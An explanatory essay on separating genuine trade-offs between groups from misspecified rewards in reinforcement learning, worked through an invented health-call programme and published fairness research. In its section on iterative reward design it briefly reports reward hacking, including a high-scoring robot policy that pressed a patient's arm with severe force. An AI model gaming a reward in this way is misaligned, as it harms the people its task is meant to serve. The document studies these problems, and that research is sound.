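# Telling genuine trade-offs between groups from a badly specified reward

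## The problem and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as high as possible. Many such systems serve several groups of people, such as patients of different ages or drivers on different roads, and their designers usually combine everything they care about into one reward. The trained system can end up benefiting one group very little. If the designer then gives that group's benefit more weight and retrains the system, the group may do better while another group that had been doing well falls behind.

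The designer needs to know whether the second group's loss was unavoidable. The system may have had a fixed amount of help to give, so that more for one group meant less for another. Or the new reward may be badly specified, and a better one would have kept the first group's gain without the second group's loss. In the first case, somebody has to decide how to divide the help or find more of it. In the second, the designer should fix the reward rather than ask the second group to accept its loss. Often the loss is partly unavoidable and partly due to the reward, and a designer who keeps correcting the reward without separating the two can shift the neglect from group to group indefinitely.

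### Policy, reward and group outcome

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For each situation, it gives either an action or a probability for each possible action, and it can be a short table or a large neural network. The reward is a single number that the system receives at each step, and the best policy under a given reward is the one with the highest expected total reward.

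*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers typically arrive at a single numerical reward. In its example, a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, the designer gives a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced, and a negative reward for every step on which the farmers' demand for irrigation goes unmet. The designer then trains the system, observes what it does, and changes the numbers if the behaviour is unsatisfactory. A reward patch is a change of this sort made to correct one observed failure. It can be a new term, weight or constraint. The paper calls the procedure "semi-blind" because the designer sees only the policies produced by the rewards tried so far, and a much better policy may exist.

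A group outcome is what a group gets from a policy, measured separately from the reward. For the farmers below the reservoir, it would be the water that reaches their fields, whatever number the designer has attached to a shortage. A policy neglects a group if it gives the group little or nothing even though it could help. If no available action would help a group, the policy is not neglecting it, even if the group is very badly off. The people running the system have to decide how little counts as "little".

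A misspecified reward is one whose best policy is not the policy its designers would choose if they saw every group's outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write the designer's real preferences over outcomes as one function, r\*, and the score that the system optimises as another, r̂. The system follows the policy with the highest expected r̂, but the worth of that policy is its expected r\*. The two functions differ because human preferences are too complex to write down exactly. The paper is about the danger from very capable systems, and its set-up has a single designer and no groups. Reading r\* as the designer's judgement on a whole list of group outcomes extends that set-up. Under this reading, whether a reward is misspecified depends on the policy it leads to, not on how crude or careful its formula is.

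### A programme with ninety calls

In an invented example, a health programme phones people with advice. Its staff can make 90 calls a week. It serves three groups, A, B and C, of 60 people each, and nobody gets more than one call a week. A call adds 0.5 units of benefit for a person in group A, 0.4 in group B and 0.3 in group C. The unit can be whatever the programme aims to produce, such as kept appointments.

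With 90 calls for 180 people, half the people must go without. If every member of a group received a call, that group would get its maximum benefit, which is 30 units for A, 24 for B and 18 for C.

If the reward is the total benefit, the best policy calls all 60 people in A, uses the remaining 30 calls on B, and calls nobody in C. The group outcomes are 30, 12 and 0, and their total of 42 is the highest that 90 calls can produce. Group C is neglected in the sense just defined, because the programme could give it up to 18 units and gives it none.

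Whether the reward is misspecified is a separate question that cannot be determined from the figures alone, because it depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer looked at 30, 12 and 0 and still wanted the largest total, the reward is right. It is wrong if the designer had assumed that every group would get something, even though the formula and the policy are the same.

The call programme is an allocation problem, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning. A call this week doesn't affect who needs one next week, so the best policy can be calculated directly, without trial and error. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller model of the same kind of situation, called a restless bandit. Each person moves between a good state and a bad one, and a planner can give a resource to only a limited number of people at each step. Receiving the resource changes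 a person's chances of being in the good state later. The planner chooses whom to help using a reward function that depends on features such as age and income, so changing the reward moves resources between groups, as it does in the call programme.

### Dominated policies and the Pareto front

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. A policy is dominated if some achievable alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. The Pareto front is the set of achievable group outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible.

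If V lists the outcomes under one policy and V′ lists those under another, then V′ dominates V when V′ᵢ ≥ Vᵢ for every entry i and V′ᵢ > Vᵢ for at least one. Hayes and colleagues state this condition for objectives, such as power output and flood risk. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies it to groups, though for prediction models rather than policies. A model is efficient if no change to it would reduce one group's loss, a measure of error, without raising another's.

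A picture with two groups helps. Let the programme serve only A and C for a week, still with 90 calls, and draw A's outcome along the horizontal axis and C's up the vertical one. Each way of using the calls is a point. The achievable points fill a rectangle 30 units wide and 18 high with its upper right corner cut off, because that corner would take 120 calls. The slanting edge left by the cut runs from 30 units for A and 9 for C to 15 for A and 18 for C, and this edge is the Pareto front. Three policies give three points:

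1. Sixty calls to A and 30 to C, for outcomes of 30 and 9.
2. Thirty calls to A and 60 to C, for outcomes of 15 and 18.
3. Forty calls to A and 30 to C, with 20 calls left unmade, for outcomes of 20 and 9.

Points 1 and 2 are the two ends of the front. Point 3 lies inside the region, and point 1 dominates it because A gets 10 more units at point 1 and C gets the same at both. Point 2 is on the front but does not dominate point 3, because A gets 15 units at point 2 and 20 at point 3.

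Now suppose a designer starts at point 3, patches the reward in favour of C, and arrives at point 2. Group C gains 9 units and group A loses 5. Most of C's gain was possible without any loss to A. Spending the 20 unmade calls on C would have brought it to 15 units with A still at 20. Only C's last 3 units required calls that had been going to A, and those 3 units account for all of A's loss. A designer who moves from point 1 to point 2 also sees C gain 9 units and A lose 15, but there every unit of C's gain required calls that had been going to A. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to know what else was achievable from the starting point.

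On the front, the groups face a genuine trade-off because, within the stated limits, no group can gain unless another loses. In the full programme with three groups, every policy that makes all 90 calls is on the front, because one more call for any group has to come from another. If ten calls move from A to C, A loses 5 units and C gains 3. Even the policy that leaves C with nothing is on the front. Being undominated is therefore a weak recommendation, since it rules out waste but does not determine which of the remaining policies is fair. A reward can be misspecified because it leads to a point inside the front or because it leads to the wrong point on it.

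*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) builds fairness into the comparison itself. It studies algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, and counts one result as better than another only if both groups' errors and the gap between those errors are smaller. Under that definition, a policy that does worse by both groups but treats them more equally is not automatically ruled out, as it would be under the Pareto definition. The difference matters when somebody defends a loss to every group as necessary for equality, because such a policy is still dominated in the sense used for the call programme.

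### Why the reward cannot be its own check

A policy that maximises a reward scores at least as well on that reward as any other available policy, so it always looks efficient by that measure. Imperfect training can leave a policy short of the maximum, but the reward still only measures how far the policy falls short of its target, and that target may be wrong.

Point 3 shows how a policy can be optimal under its reward and still be wasteful. Suppose the designer writes the reward using quotas, so that it credits benefit for only the first 40 people called in group A and the first 30 in group C, and subtracts a tiny penalty for each call. The best policy under this reward makes exactly 70 calls, because every further call would lower the score. Yet 20 more people could have had a call without making anyone worse off, and the designer could discover this only from a separate record of what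 each group received.

A patch also changes how the reward is calculated, so scores from before and after it cannot be compared. At point 1, with both groups' benefits counted equally, the reward is 30 plus 9, or 39. If the designer now counts each unit of C's benefit twice, the same policy scores 30 plus 18, or 48. The score rises by 9 although nobody has received an extra call. The group outcomes of 30 and 9 can still be compared, because the patch does not change how they are measured.

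Researchers who study misspecification use one measure to optimize a system and another to evaluate it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, train each system on a proxy reward and evaluate it on a different reward that represents what the designer wants. In one of their traffic simulations, the proxy is the average speed of the cars and the true reward counts the time people spend commuting. These can conflict, because holding a few cars back on a slip road can raise the average speed of the rest while the passengers in the held cars sit still. Verma and colleagues likewise allocate resources according to a designed reward, then measure each subgroup's benefit by the time its members spend in the good state, a measure that does not depend on how the reward weighted them.

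*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) follows the usual practice in reinforcement learning with several objectives and represents each policy by its expected returns, one for each objective's reward function. The resulting Pareto front shows trade-offs between rewards. It also shows trade-offs between group outcomes only if each function measures what its group actually gets. If the function for group C counted completed calls and the calls did C no good, a policy could look excellent for C on the plot without benefiting C at all.

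Designers can usually do the separate measurement because they can observe more than the system does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the designer and the learning agent as two parties with separate streams of observations, and allows the designer's to be richer. For instance, a programme can survey its members without feeding the answers into the reward. The survey may be flawed, especially if few people in the neglected group reply, but its questions stay the same when designers patch the reward.

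There is also reason to expect a reward to be least reliable about groups its designer didn't consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Its example is a robot that meets a new kind of terrain. By extension, if the designer of the call programme tried out the reward only on groups A and B, the weight it gives C is weak evidence of how much the designer cares about C.

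### What "genuine" depends on

Whether a trade-off is genuine depends on what the designer holds fixed. Hayes and colleagues define the front over the set of all "possible (and allowed)" policies, so the front moves when that set changes. With 90 calls, C can gain only if A or B loses. With 120 calls, the programme can raise C from 0 to 9 units while keeping A at 30 and B at 12. With 180 calls, everyone gets one, so no trade-off remains and the front shrinks to a single point, with A at 30, B at 24 and C at 18.

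Whether a trade-off exists depends on the programme's information as well as its money. Liang and colleagues define their frontier for a given set of inputs to the algorithm, so different inputs make different results achievable. Suppose that in the call programme, the 0.3 units in group C is an average over 30 people who gain 0.6 from a call and 30 who gain nothing. A programme that could tell them apart would get C its full 18 units with 30 calls instead of 60. In the two-group version, that leaves 60 calls, enough for everyone in A, so the corner of the rectangle that had been out of reach becomes achievable. The trade-off between A and C is therefore genuine only for a programme that cannot tell the two kinds of people apart.

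Holding too much fixed, by contrast, makes almost any loss look forced. If a designer compares only the two policies that came out of two successive rewards, and each is better for one group, then neither dominates the other and both appear efficient. Both could still lie well inside the front, as they would if each left 20 calls unmade. The comparison should hold fixed only what the designer cannot change for now, such as the budget, the model that all the groups share and the information available to it. The reward should be allowed to vary, because the designer is trying to find out whether a different one would have done better.

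## How neglect moves when a reward is patched one group at a time

Under a reward that counts every unit of benefit equally, the call programme leaves group C with nothing. Suppose its designer sees the outcomes of 30 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, and doubles the weight on C's benefit. A call to a person in C adds 0.3 units, so it now scores 0.6, against 0.5 for a call to A and 0.4 for a call to B. The best policy under the patched reward is to call all 60 people in C, use the other 30 calls on A, and call nobody in B.

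Group B has lost all of its 12 units, so the designer doubles B's weight too. A call to B now scores 0.8. As a result, B gets 60 calls, C gets 30, and group A, which started with the most, gets none.

| Reward | Score per call (A, B, C) | Calls (A, B, C) | Benefit (A, B, C) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 60, 30, 0 | 30, 12, 0 | 42 |
| C's weight doubled | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 30, 0, 60 | 15, 0, 18 | 33 |
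| B's weight doubled as well | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0, 60, 30 | 0, 24, 9 | 33 |

If the designer responds by doubling A's weight, all three weights equal 2. That reward ranks the possible policies exactly as the original did, so the programme returns to 60 calls for A, 30 for B and none for C. Each patch took the neglected group from zero to the most that group can get, so it looked like a success when the designer checked that group. The best achievable score also rose, from 42 to 51, then 66, then 84, although the last policy is the same as the first.

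Each of these policies makes all 90 calls, so they are all on the Pareto front, and a designer who checks only for dominated policies will find nothing wrong in any round. The designer will also see a real trade-off in every round, because C's gain required calls that had been going to other people. But the policy that gives each group 30 calls is also on the front, and it leaves no group without calls.

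The three groups here share no members, which makes it simpler to track what each one gets. When groups overlap, a patch for one also changes what the others get.

### Why a weighted sum picks extremes

In the call programme, a call to a given group scores the same whether it is the group's first or its sixtieth. The system therefore maximises the reward by ranking the groups by weight times benefit per call and working down the list. Ninety calls cover one group and half of another, so the group ranked last gets none, and changing the weights changes which group that is.

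A smaller increase in C's weight would not have avoided the problem. With the other weights at 1, raising C's weight has no effect until it reaches 4/3, because a call to C still scores less than a call to B. Just above 4/3, all 30 of B's calls go to C. The allocation then stays the same until the weight passes 5/3, when C moves ahead of A and takes 30 more calls, leaving A with 30. A designer who raises the weight in small steps will see no change for a long stretch, and then see another group suddenly lose all its calls.

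The designer could set weights of 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3.33 for C, so that every call scores 1. Every way of dividing the 90 calls then earns the same reward. Thirty calls for each group is one of the best policies, but so is the original policy, which makes no calls for C. No set of weights makes the equal division the only best policy.

The possible ways to divide all 90 calls among the three groups form a flat hexagon, whose six corners are the six ways of giving the groups 60, 30 and 0 calls. A weighted sum of the benefits is linear on this hexagon, so its maximum is at a single corner or, if there is a tie, along an edge or over the whole hexagon. The equal division is in the middle of the hexagon, so it is never the only maximum of a weighted sum.

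The extremes arise from combining a weighted sum with a constant benefit per call. If the staff could first call the people in each group who gain most, each further call to that group would add less than the one before, and staff maximizing a weighted sum might well move on to another group before finishing the first.

Calls are scarce under any reward, but when one group goes without them, the cause is the form of the objective rather than the scarcity.

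An automated allocator may also adopt an equal-weight sum when nobody has written a reward for it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested language models by having them distribute a society's resources. It found that they are strongly utilitarian by default, favouring the largest total, and that this often leads to severe inequality.

### Giving less credit for each further call

Suppose the designer changes the form of the reward instead of its weights, and maximises the sum of the logarithms of the three benefits. If a, b and c are the numbers of calls, the reward is

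log(0.5a) + log(0.4b) + log(0.3c), with a + b + c = 90.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log(0.5a) equals log 0.5 plus log a. The benefit rates therefore only add constants that no policy can change, and maximising the reward means maximising log a + log b + log c. One more call to a group that already has a calls adds about 1/a. If A had 40 calls and C had 20, moving a call from A to C would lose about 1/40 and gain about 1/20. Such moves raise the reward until all three groups have 30 calls.

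The benefits to A, B and C are then 15, 12 and 9. Compared with the original policy, A loses 15 units, C gains 9, and B is unchanged. Doubling C's weight in the original reward also reduced A's benefit by 15 units, but it reduced B's by 12 as well. The total falls from 42 to 36 under the new reward, so a designer who truly wants the largest total should not adopt it.

Patches to this reward have milder effects. If the designer weights the logarithms, the calls divide in proportion to the weights, as long as no group reaches its limit of 60. Doubling C's weight gives C 45 calls and leaves A and B with 22.5 each, which the programme can manage as an average over two weeks. Doubling B's weight as well gives A 18 calls and B and C 36 each. The same three patches still return the allocation to its starting point, but no group ever falls below 18 calls.

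The sum of logarithms, also known as Nash welfare, is one of two objectives that *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies to restless bandits, the model that Verma and colleagues use. The other, minimax reward, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. In the call programme it would give about 23 calls to A, 29 to B and 38 to C, so that each group gets roughly 11.5 units. Across three simulated domains, one of them a model of digital health, the two objectives could be several times more equitable than existing methods without a drastic loss of total benefit. These are simulations, but they suggest that changing the form of an objective can also work where decisions have later consequences.

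Using the logarithm takes more care in reinforcement learning, because it applies to a group's total over time, while the system usually receives its reward step by step. The reward at each step therefore has to depend on how much the group has already received.

### Groups that the reward leaves out

Every group in the call programme had a term in the reward from the start. In other rewards, a group may have no term, perhaps because nobody thought of it or its outcome is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

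In the model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about, and higher is always better. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, which becomes harder to satisfy as any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer's utility U depends on all L attributes, but the system optimises a proxy that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The system changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, to raise the proxy as far as possible.

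The paper's example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put the first two into the proxy because these are easier to measure. All four compete for users' attention and screen space.

The attributes can stand for group outcomes, so that a proxy on J attributes is a reward that includes J of the L groups. The paper does not apply its model to groups in this way. It has one designer with one utility function, and it leaves combining several people's preferences to future work.

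By Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the state settles down to some point, then every attribute left out of the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would create slack in the constraint, which the system could use to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the system could not have settled at that state. Applied to groups, this means that a group left out of the reward ends up with as little as possible whenever an included group could benefit at all from its share, even if nothing in the reward counts against the omitted group.

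Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be a bad one. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it is arbitrarily bad. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the designer is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If both hold, complete optimisation of any continuous, increasing proxy on too few attributes leaves the designer with utility of u or less, however low u is and whichever optimisation algorithm is used. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee always fails for some incomplete proxy.

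For a group that goes without a service, the floor is usually zero, so its loss is limited and Theorem 1 is more useful. Theorem 2 matters when a policy can leave a group worse off than it would be with no system. For example, an automated fleet could do this to drivers by holding them on a slip road.

The recommendation service example is simple enough to show what a correct patch does. Utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. We can treat the attributes as the outcomes of four groups, each with a floor of 0, and define the reward as the plain sum of the outcomes it includes.

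| Groups in the reward | Outcome for each included group | Outcome for each omitted group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none omitted | 20 |

With two groups in the reward, each gets the square root of 50, which is 7.07. When the designer adds the third, that group goes from 0 to 5.77, and the first two lose 1.30 each. When the designer adds the fourth, it goes from 0 to 5, and the other three lose 0.77 each. Every patch is right by the designer's own standard, because the total rises each time and is highest with all four groups included. Every patch also takes something from the groups already being served, and that loss is a genuine trade-off even though the reward was misspecified. Members of the first two groups could truthfully object that the correction left them worse off, but that would not make the correction a mistake.

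The losses are also much smaller than in the call programme, because the constraint is curved. Each further gain for one group takes more resources than the last, so even a weighted sum spreads resources across the groups it includes. If all four groups are in the reward and the designer doubles the weight of one, that group rises from 5 to 7.56 and the others fall to 3.78. In this setting, a group that falls to zero after a patch has probably been dropped from the reward.

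Neglect can move from one group to another if the reward can include only a limited number of groups. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume such a limit because it is hard to list and engineer everything that matters. If the reward has room for only two of the four groups, the designer can add a third only by dropping one of the first two, which then falls from 7.07 to 0. By Theorem 1, some group will be at its floor after every such patch once the system has settled. The neglect will keep moving until the designer finds a way to include all the groups.

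### Changing the reward while the system runs

The second half of the same paper describes when repeated correction can also work. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it, or turns the system off.

Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. The system might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, so a designer who must plan for the worst case does best to turn it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only if it uses the resources this frees to raise an included one. They also assume that utility is concave, so that further gains to an attribute are worth no more than earlier ones, and that the constraint is convex, so that a halfway mix of two possible states is also possible.

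Which attributes the proxy should include depends on their sensitivity, which the paper defines as the rate at which utility rises with an attribute divided by the rate at which the constraint tightens. This is the utility gained per unit of scarce resources. By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then close to the current state any rise in the proxy is also a rise in true utility. Since this holds only nearby, the designer must check again and choose new attributes before the system has moved far. If the system changes the world little between checks, utility keeps improving until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

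This procedure may stop short of the best state. If the system can also hold every omitted attribute constant, and the designer puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy in each round, the process converges to a state that is optimal for the designer.

In the four-group example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so the group with the lowest outcome is the most sensitive. The outcomes start at 8, 4, 4 and 2, and their squares add up to 100. The designer first writes a reward for the groups at 8 and 2 and holds the others at 4. Those two groups share 68 of the 100, so each moves to 5.83. The designer then pairs one of the groups at 5.83 with one at 4, which moves both to 5, and does the same with the remaining pair. After three patches every group has 5, and the total has risen from 18 to 20. The group that began at 8 has lost 3, but the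 neglect has not moved to another group.

In the call programme, holding B at 30 calls while patching the reward for C would have protected B but not A, because with C's weight doubled, all 60 remaining calls would have gone to C. With logarithms in place of the weighted sum, the same step gives A and C 30 calls each, and no further patch is needed.

These guarantees require the designer to observe every attribute at every check and to know how much each is worth at the margin. They also assume that the system is efficient and can hold other attributes constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call both assumptions difficult to implement. A designer who patches the reward after each complaint, and checks only the group that complained, has neither the observations nor the protection for other groups that the proofs depend on.

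### How designers revise rewards in practice

Actual practice is closer to that last case. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they wrote a linear reward, essentially a weighted sum, and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the system learned a satisfactory policy. According to the paper, its writers knew of no research into the consequences of working this way.

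For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a small simulated world. In it, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

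Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward included a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the agent scored higher on that reward by staying near the water. This resembles a reward that works for the group its designer tested but fails for another, although the comparison goes beyond the study, which had one task and no groups.

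Most participants chose their four numbers by judging how good each state was in itself, and few considered how rewards add up over many steps. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and half of the participants made at least one reward patch, meaning they named a specific fault and then edited the reward to correct it. Later versions were not reliably better. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in at least the easier layouts. For 15 of them, an earlier reward performed much better than the final one with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. If trial and error is this unreliable with one objective and a clear measure of success, there is little reason to expect it to produce a good balance between several groups.

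Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods, most of which have a model write a reward as computer code, train a policy on it, and revise the code based on the results. Extra rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. According to the paper, this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. In a problem structured like the call programme, adjusting coefficients can only move the policy from one corner to another. Policies with high scores could also cause harm. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

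Another way to automate the process is to learn the patch from comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start by training a policy on a flawed reward. They learn a correction from judgments of whether this policy or a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, behaves better, then repeat the process with the corrected reward. In simulations of highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening task, the results of several other methods fluctuated or got worse as the judgments accumulated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in a reward causing large changes in the policy, as also happens in the call programme when C's weight passes 4/3. Their method was much steadier in three of the four simulations. It penalises any correction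 to the reward on comparisons that the original reward already got right, and without its penalties the results became less stable in all four.

Their judgments came from a computer that knew the true reward, not from people, and the results are single scores for the whole task. These scores show that one repair can undo another, but not which groups are harmed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* and the study by Booth and colleagues do not report outcomes by group either. The direct measurements of how a correction affects other groups come from outside reinforcement learning.

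### Measured effects on other groups

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examines methods for reducing bias in models that classify people from tables of data. It finds that these methods often help the disadvantaged group but significantly harm the advantaged one. The paper then applies one of the leading methods only to the disadvantaged group and keeps the original predictions for the other group. The disadvantaged group still gained and the advantaged group no longer lost, except in one task, where the paper attributes the difference to random variation between training runs.

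Much of the loss in those experiments was therefore avoidable. This was because the system could use different rules for the two groups, and a favourable prediction for one person did not use up anything another person needed. If the predictions decided who received one of a fixed number of loans, extra approvals in one group would mean fewer in the other, and part of the trade-off would return. The city of Amsterdam had to deal with bias shifting between groups in a real system, a model for welfare applications that it had reweighted.

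A correction can make one group worse off without making any other group better off. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies corrections aimed at one kind of bias in language models and measures their effect on other kinds, using a score that combines a model's command of language with its freedom from stereotypes. Corrections aimed at racial bias lowered the score for professions by 3.20 points on average, but they also lowered the score for race by 1.70 points. Corrections aimed at bias about professions lowered the score for professions too, by 3.16 points. The study compares kinds of bias rather than groups of people, but the same reasoning applies to groups. If a patch leaves its target group and every other group worse off, the designer should undo it before discussing how to divide the losses.

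Designers can also measure such side effects in advance and use them to choose the next correction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a way to do this for text-to-image models. The procedure starts with a list of priorities and a matrix of how correcting each kind of bias affects the others. In each round, it makes the correction whose overall effects best match the priorities, and it stops when the weighted bias falls below a threshold.

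A designer of the call programme could draw up a similar matrix for its patches, but would have to update it after each one, because one patch can greatly change the side effects of the next. Under the original reward, doubling B's weight gives B 12 more units, takes 15 from A and leaves C unchanged, because C has none to lose. Once the designer has doubled C's weight, the same patch gives B 24 more units and takes 15 from A and 9 from C.

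## Which limits are real, and how a reward can be wrong within them

Four limits matter most when one group loses after a patch, and each has its own remedy. They are a fixed budget, a shared model that cannot fit every group, group membership that is unavailable to the model or off limits to it, and noisy or missing data.

### The budget

When the staff of the call programme are already making all 90 calls, moving ten of them to C adds 3 units to C's benefit and takes 4 units from B's or 5 from A's. For each unit C gains, therefore, B loses 4/3 units or A loses 5/3. C's calls jumped at these same two weights when the designer raised C's weight in small steps.

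No reward can change these rates, which depend only on how much a call helps each group. More money could prevent the loss, so whoever sets the budget can compare the price of ten extra calls with the 4 units that B would otherwise lose. Shorter calls could also prevent it, if they worked as well. The budget is usually somebody's decision, so a designer who calls a loss unavoidable should give the figure that makes it unavoidable.

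### The shared model and what it can see

Groups can face a trade-off even when nothing is scarce. Suppose the programme also sends every member a weekly text message, and a model chooses whether it goes out in the morning or the evening. Messages cost nothing, and each one read is worth 0.1 units, so each group of 60 can gain up to 6 units. Members of group A are under 30, those in B are between 30 and 60, and those in C are over 60. Groups A and C read messages only in the morning, and group B only in the evening.

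The model takes each person's age as input, but it is so simple that it can use only one cut-off. Everyone younger than the cut-off gets the message at one time of day, and everyone older gets it at the other. The model can also choose the same time for everyone.

| Rule | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning up to age 30, evening above | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Evening up to age 60, morning above | 0 | 6 | 6 |
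| Morning for everyone | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With one cut-off, no rule can fully serve all three groups. A designer who patches the reward to help whichever group is getting nothing will move from one row of the table to another, much as in the call programme. A second cut-off would give all three groups 6 units, so the trade-off is genuine for the simple model but disappears with a slightly more flexible one.

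Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) explain in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that a linear model may fit one group well and another poorly, because it can approximate a curved relationship well only over a small range of inputs.

Now suppose the model has no access to anyone's age. If nothing else distinguishes the 180 members, even a very large model cannot tell them apart. When it sends a share p of the messages in the morning, A and C each get 6p units and B gets 6(1 − p), so B can gain only if A and C lose. The same trade-off arises if the programme records people's ages but a law or an internal rule bars the model from using them.

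The designer could seek permission to use group membership, or measure whatever group membership was a proxy for. Here, the programme could ask people when they read their messages, and it would no longer need to know their ages.

### Noise and missing data

Sometimes a model serves a group badly because no model could do better with the same inputs. Chen and colleagues separate this cause from others by splitting a group's average error into parts. For squared error, the split is a plain sum:

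error for a group = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the same inputs. Bias is the extra error of the model's typical prediction across the training sets it might have had, and a large bias usually means the model is too rigid. Variance is the extra error from learning on one particular sample. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more examples from the group can reduce variance. Reducing noise requires measuring something new about the people concerned.

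Noise alone is not a trade-off. If the programme doesn't record some of what determines whether people in C keep their appointments, it will predict less accurately for C without predicting any better for A, so C's outcome will get worse and no other group will gain.

Requiring equal errors across groups can make predictions worse for one group without improving them for another. Suppose that, because of noise, even the best possible predictor is wrong for 10% of people in A and 20% of people in C. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, a model can equalise their expected errors only by using additional information or by adding bias or variance to the best predictor. Without new information, the designer could equalise the errors by making the predictions for A worse until they too were wrong 20% of the time. The resulting model would be dominated by the best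 predictor, which is more accurate for A and equally accurate for C.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, measured how missing data affect a classifier that has to treat groups similarly. They used two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, and randomly erased inputs from people's records. The probability of erasing each input was 10% for one group, and rose from 10% to 50% and then 70% for the other. They then estimated the highest accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping the groups' error rates within a given distance of each other.

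That limit fell as more of the second group's data went missing. Wang and colleagues explain that this group's outcomes became harder to predict, and the fairness constraint then lowered overall performance because the model had to perform similarly for both groups. The front they report compares accuracy with a measure of fairness, not one group's outcome with another's, but it shows how a constraint can spread a loss that started in one group's data. They advise collecting data when one group has far more missing entries, and changing the model when it doesn't fit the group.

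The designer may struggle to tell which of these remedies applies, because noise is difficult to estimate when people's records contain many variables. Chen and colleagues train on samples of different sizes and fit each group's error to the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the noise plus any bias that more data will not remove. If the first term is still large, more examples should help. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when the designer compares two models on the same data.

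With a fixed budget, missing information also increases how much one group must lose for another to gain a given amount. In the earlier variant where half of C gains 0.6 units from a call and the other half gains nothing, ten calls add 3 units if the programme cannot tell the two halves apart and 6 units if it can. B loses 4 units either way if those calls are taken from B. Better information therefore halves B's loss for each unit C gains, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone gets help. If the reward is still the total benefit, the best policy with this information calls the 30 people in C who respond, then all 60 people in A, and nobody in B.

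### Why prediction alone does not force a trade-off

Under some conditions, a single predictor can be the best possible one for every group at once. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, state this as a short observation. Let f(x) be the prediction for a person with inputs x, and let a loss measure how far it is from the truth. A Bayes-optimal predictor f\* chooses, separately for each x, the prediction with the lowest expected loss among people with those inputs. A group g is any set of inputs, such as everyone over 60, and groups may overlap. If L(f, g) is the average loss of f over group g, then f\* is Bayes-optimal exactly when

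L(f\*, g) ≤ L(h, g) for every group g and every alternative predictor h.

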